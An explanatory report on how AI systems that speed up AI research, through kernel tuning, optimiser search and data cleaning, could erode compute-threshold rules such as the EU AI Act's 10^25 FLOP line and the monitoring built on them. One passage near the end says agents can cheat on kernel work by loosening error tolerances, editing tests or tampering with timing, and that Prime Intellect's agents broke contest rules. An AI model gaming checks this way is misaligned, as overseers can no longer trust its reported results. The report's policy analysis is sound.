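# AI systems that help design their successors, and what this does to compute-based monitoring

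## Training compute and the rules that count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Governments use it to decide which models need closer oversight by setting a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two of these. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) takes on extra duties once training has used more than 10^25 operations. A United States executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

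A compute threshold is a number of training operations and doesn't measure what a model can do. Suppose that training a model good enough to find serious flaws in software takes 2 × 10^25 operations this year, so its developer has to notify the European Commission. Next year, better methods cut the requirement to a third, and another developer reaches the same ability with 7 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Regulators might cope by revising the number every few years if people alone did the research behind such savings, but AI systems now do a growing part of it, including work on their own successors. Whether compute-based rules and monitoring can keep up depends largely on how much this speeds up the savings.

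### Counting the operations

In a training run, a model processes a very large body of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures the error, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. The main run, called pre-training, consists of trillions of these predictions.

Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One such operation is, for instance, a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP here is a total, like the kilometres on an odometer, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. About 53,000 of these chips would reach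 the European threshold in the same time.

Two facts about a model are enough for a decent estimate: its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens in its training, D. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explain the arithmetic. To make a prediction, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. To work out how each parameter should change, it performs about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

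C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the European threshold. That is only about 6% lower than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which includes the extra computation that long texts require.

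Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these, N is the number of active parameters. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the European line. An error no bigger than the one for Llama would be enough to put the true figure above it.

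Post-training covers the later stages in which developers tune a model for instructions, reasoning or tool use. If a model is just below a compute threshold, a modest amount of post-training may push it over, depending on whether the rules count it. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because in 2024 it usually took around 1% of the compute of pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among language models. Within a year, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate of about 20% of total training compute for DeepSeek's R1, a model built for reasoning. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes post-training in the count.

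Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed that the chips actually reach, typically 20% to 60% for language models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission in which 370,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, with a top speed near 10^15 operations per second, came to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed. According to Erben and colleagues, estimates from hardware and from parameters usually agree, and differ by at most a factor of two. That is accurate enough to sort models into broad classes, but far too rough to place a model that sits 3% below a limit.

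### Efficiency, the part that no meter shows

Two developers can use the same 10^25 operations for training and end up with very different models. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per operation of training compute. It rises with better model designs, training methods and code, and with cleaner data. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a single improvement cuts the compute needed for the same result.

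Developers sometimes publish figures for their efficiency gains. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3, it reported a gain of about 2.5× in "overall scaling efficiency" over the model's predecessor (Kimi, 2026). *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the predecessor had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gain holds at that size, the newer methods would produce an equally good model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

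Researchers combine efficiency and compute in one quantity, effective compute:

E = A × C

C is a model's training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. E is the number of operations the developer would have needed to get the same result with the base year's methods.

| Case | A | C (FLOP) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base year | 1 | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
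| Twice the compute | 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Twice the efficiency | 2 | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Base-year ability, better methods | 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 |

Doubling the compute and doubling the efficiency lead to the same E and the same expected capability, but only doubling the compute raises the number that a regulator sees. People who design thresholds worry about the case in the bottom row, where the base year's model can be reproduced with half the operations.

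The same equation gives the length of time a compute threshold covers models of a given ability. Suppose training a model takes k times the threshold in the base year, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. The compute needed to train an equally capable model then falls to the threshold after log k / log g years. With k = 10, that takes 3.3 years if efficiency doubles every year, and one year if it grows tenfold. These rates are only illustrations, but if AI speeds up the research, g rises and a legislature has less time to react.

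The equation is only bookkeeping, and A can't be measured directly. Researchers have to infer it by comparing models on a test, and the answer depends on the test. For example, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes a model with at most 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, or about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than half the figure for DeepSeek's larger V4 model. Before post-training, the newer model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam (74.1 against 73.5), and on the programming test HumanEval (79.4 against 76.8). It scored lower on a test of factual recall (42.3 against 55.2) and was also clearly behind on long documents. A researcher using HumanEval would conclude that efficiency had more than doubled within the year, but one using the factual recall test would find no such gain.

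E = A × C also assumes that efficiency is the same for small and large runs, but some improvements help mainly in large runs. Some of the gains that need the least compute come after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

### Why regulators chose compute

No law uses effective compute, though it may track ability better than raw compute does. Heim and Koessler advised against using it because researchers have not agreed on a test to base the measure on, a developer knows the result only after training, an outside check could expose trade secrets, and a developer could make a model do badly on purpose. Raw compute has none of these problems, and much of the case for it is practical.

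Training compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls steadily as its training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with lower error tend to do better on useful tasks. Compute is also a single number that anyone with the right records can calculate. Developers know it in advance because they have to plan training runs that use thousands of chips for months. Outsiders can check it, since a company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long without looking at the customer's data or model design. Compute also tracks cost. At the chip rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts university groups and most start-ups.

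Compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They want regulators to use a compute threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Safeguards should then depend on tests of what each model can do. European law treats online platforms in roughly this way, requiring a risk assessment once a platform reaches 45 million monthly users. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also consider thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and want lawmakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

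Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is hard to dodge, because a developer who trims a training run to stay below it gets a weaker model. This is true as long as training methods stay the same, but AI that does AI research could improve them. When methods improve, a developer can trim the run without getting a weaker model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this, but they regard it as natural progress rather than evasion, and they expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. A threshold used as a filter misses the model in either case, so the distinction matters mainly for assigning blame.

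The expectation of gradual change matters more, and it looks less secure than it did. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote a year later that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. They named two developments that could undermine compute thresholds: faster efficiency gains and post-training old models with little compute. They judged that training compute was still growing faster than efficiency at the time, but warned that the measurements were poor.

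### Who does the counting

For a compute threshold to work, someone has to find out which training runs exceed it. Compute-based monitoring comes in three forms, which differ mainly in whom the regulator has to trust.

The simplest rules rely on developers to declare their own large runs. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the compute threshold or will cross it. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be reasonably certain that a model will cross the threshold when it commits its chips to the run, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. Regulators can then ask for two estimates of the training compute, one based on hardware and one based on parameters, and check whether they match. This catches careless reports and clumsy lies, but not undeclared runs.

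Data centres and cloud providers could fill that gap by reporting their largest users, since they already keep the records for billing. Erben and colleagues discuss identity checks on big customers, similar to banks' anti-money-laundering checks, and a public register of large computing clusters and their owners. The register matters because a developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider to report it.

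The most ambitious proposals would build hardware or software into chips to record what the chips have been used for or limit what they can do. A regulator would then have to trust the chip and its maker, but not the developer or the data centre.

Falling compute needs affect all of these rules. A training run of 10^25 operations over 90 days needs about 3,200 chips if each runs at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, training a model of the same ability in the same time takes about 320. A register that covers clusters of a thousand chips or more would include the first cluster and miss the second, even if everyone reported honestly.

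### From AI research to the threshold

Several things have to happen before AI that helps with research can weaken a compute threshold, and each of them could fail.

AI systems first have to take over a real share of research labour, the work of thinking up, coding and analysing experiments. Some of this has begun. Kimi reports that late in the development of Kimi K3, an early version of the model did most of the team's work on optimising kernels, the small programs that run directly on the chips. Faster kernels mostly let a chip run closer to its top speed, so the training run takes fewer hours and costs less but uses the same number of operations. This kind of help therefore does not by itself bring any model under a compute threshold, though it can do so indirectly by freeing chips for other experiments.

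The extra labour then has to raise algorithmic efficiency. Testing ideas requires experiment compute, the chips that a developer sets aside for research rather than for the final training run. If a laboratory has ten times as many artificial researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments. However, a more efficient training method yields a better model, which may be a better researcher. If this feedback loop is strong enough, efficiency gains could accelerate without any new chips.

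Higher efficiency also brings a model under the compute threshold only if the developer uses it to make the training run smaller, and the leading developers generally have not. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to put its savings into larger models rather than lower spending. A company that does this stays above the threshold. The models that fall below it are more likely to come from developers slightly behind the leaders, who use newer methods to match the previous year's models with fewer chips.

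Finally, a model that falls below the threshold matters only if regulators would have wanted to catch it. Society may have adapted by then, for instance by fixing the software flaws that such a model could find. The European Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk on other grounds, though its staff would first have to learn that the model exists and what it can do.

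## What AI systems do today to make training cheaper

AI systems now help at nearly every stage of building a model, from the code that runs on the chips to the repair of crashed training runs. Most of this help reduces the operations, hours or money needed for training, but only a reduction in operations can bring a model below a compute threshold.

Rearranging the hardware estimate of training compute gives the length of a training run:

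T = C / (n × p × u)

C is the training compute, n the number of chips, p the top speed of each chip, u the share of that speed the chip reaches, and T the length of the run in hours. The cost is n × T times the hourly price of a chip. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations on about 3,500 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed. The run takes about 100 days. The table compares this run with three ways of making it cheaper.

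| Case | Operations | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1.2 × 10^25 | 100 | 100% |
| Faster chip code (u rises from 40% to 50%) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 80 | 80% |
| Better training method (a fifth fewer steps) | 9.6 × 10^24 | 80 | 80% |
| Chips at half the price | 1.2 × 10^25 | 100 | 50% |

The better method and the faster code each save 20 days and a fifth of the money, so the developer has no reason to prefer one over the other. But only the better method takes the model below the European threshold of 10^25 operations, because it is a compute multiplier (of 1.25 here), which means training needs fewer operations. Faster code may even increase the number of operations, since the same budget now pays for a quarter more of them.

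Faster code can also lead regulators to underestimate training compute when they calculate it from hardware. If they know that 3,500 chips ran for 80 days but still assume the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they get 9.6 × 10^24 operations. A model that is 20% over the threshold then appears to be just under it.

### The search loop

Much of the work AI systems do to make training cheaper follows one procedure. A person supplies a working program and a way to score it automatically, such as by its running time. A language model proposes a change to the program, and a computer runs the new version in a small test. If the score improves, the new version replaces the old one. These steps repeat for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

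Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a very simple system of this kind called autoresearch. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, an AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result is better and discards it otherwise. The agent repeats this overnight. The human researcher only writes instructions in plain English and never edits the training code.

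AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a population of programs instead of only the best one. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how a language model "mutates" some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The population seems to matter, because the system did clearly worse when Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025) gave the language model the same initial program every time.

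The kind of saving the loop finds depends on how changes are scored. Under Karpathy's five-minute limit, faster code improves the score because the model trains on more text in that time, and a better training method improves it because the model learns more from the same text. A better score therefore doesn't show whether the agent has found a compute multiplier. Finding out requires counting the operations used in training before and after the change.

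### Chip code

Kernels suit the loop well because a computer can quickly test whether a new kernel gives the same output as the old one, and then time it.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster kernel for training Gemini, Google's main family of models. The kernel multiplies large matrices in smaller blocks, or tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write a rule for choosing tile sizes, using half of the matrix shapes from real workloads for the search and the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster than with the rule that engineers had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Together, these figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. The new rule changed the order of the operations but not their number.

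Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) also reports that a better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Some of that hardware may go to experiments, but the rule doesn't change the operations in any given training run either. AlphaEvolve did find a method that reduces operations when multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers. It uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. Google DeepMind presents this as a mathematical discovery, not as a saving in training.

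A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the payments company Klarna had used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models (the design behind most language models) while improving the model's quality. Faster kernels alone wouldn't normally improve quality, so the training method may have changed as well. But the report gives a figure only for speed, which isn't enough to calculate a compute multiplier.

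Other companies have had similar results. *CUDA-L2* (2025) describes a system that used a language model and trial and error to write matrix multiplication kernels for NVIDIA's A100 chip. Across 1,000 matrix sizes, the kernels ran 11.4% faster on average than NVIDIA's own automatically tuned library. *KernelEvolve* (2025), from Meta, reports that most kernels in one case study ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast, and that development took hours instead of the weeks engineers had needed.

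The most dramatic numbers come from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new Claude model. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude gets code that trains a small language model and has to make it run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, adds that the code runs on an ordinary processor, without AI chips, and gives the average speedups so far. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

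| Date | Model | Speedup over the starting code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× |

Data Science Dojo reports 69.61× for the later Mythos 5. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

The trend is good evidence that Claude has become much better at this kind of work, but weak evidence of how much faster a large training run could be, because the speedup depends on how slow the starting code was. Code that a person can make four times as fast in a working day has a lot of room for improvement. NVIDIA's library has far less, and the AI-written kernels gained 11% over it. Anthropic's test also measures running time, so even a 52× speedup doesn't show how many operations a model of a given ability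 needs.

### Chips that few people write code for

A fast chip is of little use for training without fast kernels, and most of the good ones are written for NVIDIA's chips. AI could close some of that gap by writing kernels for other makers' chips. This matters most in China, where American export controls keep developers from buying the best Western chips and push them towards Huawei's Ascend line.

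*AscendGYM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, 2026) tested AI agents on the 17 easiest of the 48 kernels it collected from real workloads on Ascend chips. Each agent combined a language model with a coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. It started from a working kernel and could submit up to 80 new versions, whose speed counted only if their results were correct.

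Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code did best, making all 17 kernels faster and more than doubling the speed of seven. GPT-5.6 with Codex also sped up all of them, by an average of 1.69×, but the same model averaged only 1.05× with Claude Code. About 70% of the combinations stayed below 1.2×. The largest gain on any kernel was 3.29×, but the median gain was under 10% on 13 of the 17.

Even a large speedup to one kernel yields a smaller speedup for the whole model. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one kernel takes up 8.77% of the computing time when a small Qwen model processes a prompt, so doubling the kernel's speed would save about 4.4% of the total.

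*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how the same institute post-trained DeepSeek's V4 models on Ascend chips, using an agent to write and test kernels. In an early trial, better tile sizes alone cut the time for a common matrix multiplication by 6.55%.

All of this widens the range of hardware on which a developer can carry out a large training run, without lowering the operation count. A monitoring scheme that depends on NVIDIA or on American export licences would miss a run of 10^25 operations on Ascend chips. Clark, in *Import AI 482*, also sees AscendGYM as a way to narrow the gap between Chinese and Western chips. In the current results, though, the two models that best tune Huawei's chips are American, and the best Chinese model, GLM-5.3, came third.

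### Optimisers, architectures and hyperparameters

Real compute multipliers come from changes to how a model learns, such as changes to its optimiser, hyperparameters or architecture. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text. Hyperparameters are settings chosen in advance, such as the size of each adjustment, and the architecture is the layout of the model. If a better optimiser reaches the same prediction error with 20% fewer tokens, training compute also falls by 20%, according to the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D.

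Most public evidence on AI's part in making training cheaper comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a set prediction error as fast as possible on eight NVIDIA H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reviewed the contest's history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. One early record introduced Muon, an optimiser that developers later used for much larger models, including Kimi K2.

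The contest also shows that training time can fall much faster than the number of operations. METR cites an estimate that since OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 in 2019, the time to match it on the same hardware has fallen 707-fold. Two analyses put the gain in efficiency per operation at about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year, which compounds to roughly 30- or 40-fold over seven years. That leaves a factor of about 20 for improvements such as better kernels and shorter number formats, which let a chip run operations faster. Treating the fall in training time as a measure of algorithmic efficiency would therefore overstate the gain by that factor.

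In 2025, AI agents were bad at this. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. An agent got the code of one record and had to match the next, sometimes with hints that described the human solution. The score was the share of the human speedup that the agent recovered:

(t_old − t_agent) / (t_old − t_new)

An agent's score is the share of the human speedup it recovers. If people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it would score 50%. Without hints, none of the agents averaged more than 20%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged about 40% when given pseudocode (an outline of the program) and 46% when given every kind of hint. Zhao and colleagues then had o3-mini build each solution on its own previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the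 second and none of the third, so its gains didn't accumulate.

Agents soon began to set records too. By April 2026, the official history credited four records jointly to an AI system and a human. METR rated the ideas behind all four as shallow or moderate, though recent human records looked similar. Two improved kernels, which saved time but not operations. A third changed how the chips share work and how the layers connect. The fourth, from a system called Station, changed the learning rate and started training on shorter stretches of text, which can save operations.

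Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) is more useful for compute thresholds, because the score was the number of training steps, regardless of running time. The company, which works on AI training, let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, experiment on its idle chips for two weeks. They could change the optimiser and hyperparameters, but not the model or the data. With those fixed, fewer steps mean fewer operations, except that some optimisers need extra arithmetic at each step.

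Claude reached the target in 2,930 training steps and Codex in 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. Claude's improvement on the human record is a compute multiplier of 1.02. This took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on H200 chips, with around 100 human interventions, mostly just to check on progress. The agents also relied heavily on ideas that people had just published in the contest. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new in one phase, neither agent improved on the baseline.

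A 2% saving could be worth the 14,000 chip-hours used to find it. At the rate in the European Commission's example (370,000 H100 hours for 6.5 × 10^23 operations), a run of 10^25 operations takes about 5.7 million hours. Two per cent of that is 114,000 hours, about eight times as many as the search used. But the gain found on a toy model would also have to hold for a model at the European threshold.

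Karpathy ran his autoresearch agent on nanochat, his open-source project for training small chatbots. Over two days, it ran about 700 experiments and found around 20 real improvements, according to Data Science Dojo. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy found that the changes also helped a 24-layer one. Together, they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. A later entry on 14 March 2026, which RepoPilot links to autoresearch, cut it to 1.65 hours.

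nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks entries by time on eight H100 chips, so the 11% is a saving in hours. The entries just before autoresearch show how mixed such a ranking can be. One switched to 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster without any change in the number of operations. Another switched to a different dataset, which can make each operation teach the model more.

### Data and post-training

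Cleaner data acts as a compute multiplier if it lets a model reach the same ability with fewer tokens. AI suits this work because nobody could read trillions of tokens, and even a small model can recognise a lot of junk. By February 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using its coding agent, Codex, to clean datasets. Google DeepMind lists generating synthetic data (text that a model writes for use in training) among AlphaEvolve's applications. Neither company has given a compute multiplier for this work.

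Filtering training data with a small model could save far more compute than it uses. For example, training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes roughly 9 × 10^24 operations. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a filter model with one billion parameters could read the whole dataset in 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the training run. If it removed a fifth of the tokens without hurting the result, training would need 1.8 × 10^24 fewer operations, thirty times what the filter used. The net saving from synthetic data is less clear, because generating trillions of tokens with a large model can take a lot of compute. Some of the compute saved in the training run is then used to generate the data instead. The same is true of distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's outputs.

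Agents are also getting better at post-training. In the PostTrainBench test, agents try to raise a small model's score on a particular exam. According to Clark, the best agents scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions the models' own developers made.

FrontierML, a newer test of 21 machine learning tasks, measures how well agents do on a fixed budget. They get $10, $50 or $200 per task for computing time and data, and may build on existing models or train their own. Clark reports that the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, gained 45.4 points with $10 and 58.8 with $200, while a human researcher gained 56 and 66.1. So the agent needed $200 to do slightly better than the human did with $10. Scores per dollar also depend on chip prices and on how much an agent relies on models that others have already paid to train, so they can't be used as a measure of algorithmic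 efficiency.

### Keeping runs alive

Large training runs fail often enough that keeping them running is a job in itself, and AI now does some of that work. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours, compared with the two or three days such work would normally take.

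Repairs like this save time and money because thousands of chips stop standing idle. They also save the operations that a crashed job has to repeat, but an uninterrupted training run still needs as many operations as before. Fixing a bug in the training method, however, can make the model learn more per operation, which counts as a compute multiplier. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, Station discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring the setting for how far back the model looks in the text, a bug that people had missed for months.

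### Where the loop breaks

A search that keeps whatever scores better will also keep some lucky results. Two runs of the same training code end with slightly different errors because they start from different random numbers. If one useless change in a hundred looks like an improvement by chance, 700 experiments will produce about seven false improvements, which is a lot compared with 20 real ones. Researchers usually repeat the promising runs to filter these out, and the contest that Prime Intellect's agents entered requires results to meet a statistical threshold for the same reason. But repeating runs uses up experiment compute, which slows the search.

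The agents also discarded good ideas. Prime Intellect found that they often tried a new optimiser without first adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, and dropped it when it did badly. They seem to have given up too early on a family of optimisers that includes SOAP, which later became part of both agents' best solutions. Codex sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had come down, though much of the improvement appears as it falls. Both agents tended to add components and rarely removed any. A thorough round of removing parts from Claude's final solution and retuning some settings saved about 20 more steps, a third of its eventual lead over the human record.

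Scale is a harder problem because a small test can't show whether a change will work in a much larger model. METR points out that training 124 million parameters probably looks very different from training 100 billion or more. Muon did carry over to large models, and nanochat accepts only changes that should work for models of different depths. But a change that works at 12 and 24 layers may still fail in a model a thousand times larger. Anthropic has seen this in safety research, where a team of Claude agents far outperformed two human researchers on a small version of a problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to its production models.

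An agent can also raise its score by cheating. In kernel work, it might loosen the tolerance for errors, edit the test or interfere with the timing. The instructions in *AscendGYM* forbid all three, and the evaluation system freezes a copy of each submission and measures the winner again at the end. In *SLAI T-Rex*, the agent can read the accuracy test but can't change it. Prime Intellect's staff had to step in when their agents broke the rules of the contest. A developer who misses this kind of cheating may find out only in a full-size run, when the expected saving doesn't appear.

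A loop that proposes and tests code changes can do little without a quick automatic score. Novikov and colleagues name this requirement as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. It helps explain why the best-documented savings are in time. A kernel needs only a short test, and a faster one does the same arithmetic in a small model or a huge one. Testing a new optimiser or architecture takes a whole training run, and the results of a small run may not hold in a large one. An agent that looks for compute multipliers therefore needs far more compute for experiments than one that tunes kernels.

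## How much AI has sped up AI research

Most AI research, unlike kernel tuning, has no quick automatic score. People still choose what to study, interpret odd results and decide which changes go into a large training run. A 52-fold speedup on one coding test could therefore accompany a large speedup of the whole research process, or hardly any.

AI laboratories have published two kinds of evidence about how much AI has sped up the research process as a whole. The first is counts of activity, such as lines of code and tasks finished by agents, which are easy to collect but only loosely connected to progress. The second is how fast their newest models improve, which measures progress more directly but doesn't show how much of it is due to AI.

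### Code, surveys and delegated tasks

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

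Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more a researcher produces overall, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The gain was above 2× in every model Kwa considered, though some colleagues at METR disagree. A simplified calculation shows how eight times as much code can lead to only about twice the research output. It treats output as the product of coding and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of the work. If coding is a third of the work and the rest stays the same, output rises by 8^(1/3), or 2×. If coding is half of the work, output rises 2.8×.

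In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 people from its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic staff survey in May 2026 and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions, and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI increases their output.

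"Four times" is also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, uses a strict definition, under which a company has a fourfold labour speedup if it would be just as happy to give up AI and have its technical staff do all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this.

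Choosing what to do next is the part of research that people have handed over to AI least. Anthropic tested how well Claude does this, using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that newer models are getting better at choosing next steps too, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly.

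OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the top tenth used $7,000 or more. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI's records began in January 2025.

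Agent-workdays measure effort, so three days an agent spends on a dead end count as much as three days on a breakthrough. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than these metrics imply, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

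How much time this saves depends on how much work is left for a person when the agent fails. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the person still has to do the whole task. At a 23% success rate, the average task then takes 2.6 hours of human time, which is barely worth the effort. At 46% it takes just under two hours, a speedup of about 1.5×, and at 79% it takes less than one hour.

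The rise from 23% to 46% may also reflect a change in the tasks that researchers delegate. Suppose agents never improve, and succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If monitoring makes up a quarter of the tasks and serving the rest, the overall success rate is 39%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and raise monitoring's share to half, the rate climbs to 52%. However, OpenAI reports that agents now get more complex tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this, since a two-hour monitoring job and a two-hour coding job fall into the same group. A cleaner test would give every new model the same tasks.

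### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the models themselves. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

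The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Between March 2024 and October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year. Since then they have risen by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
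| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would be no surprise |

The estimate of 1.4× matters because the main result depends on how slowly Anthropic was improving its models before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier pace was 20 points a year, for example, the speedup is only about 1.45×. The ratio also assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down, which is harder to check now that the best models get nearly everything right on many benchmarks.

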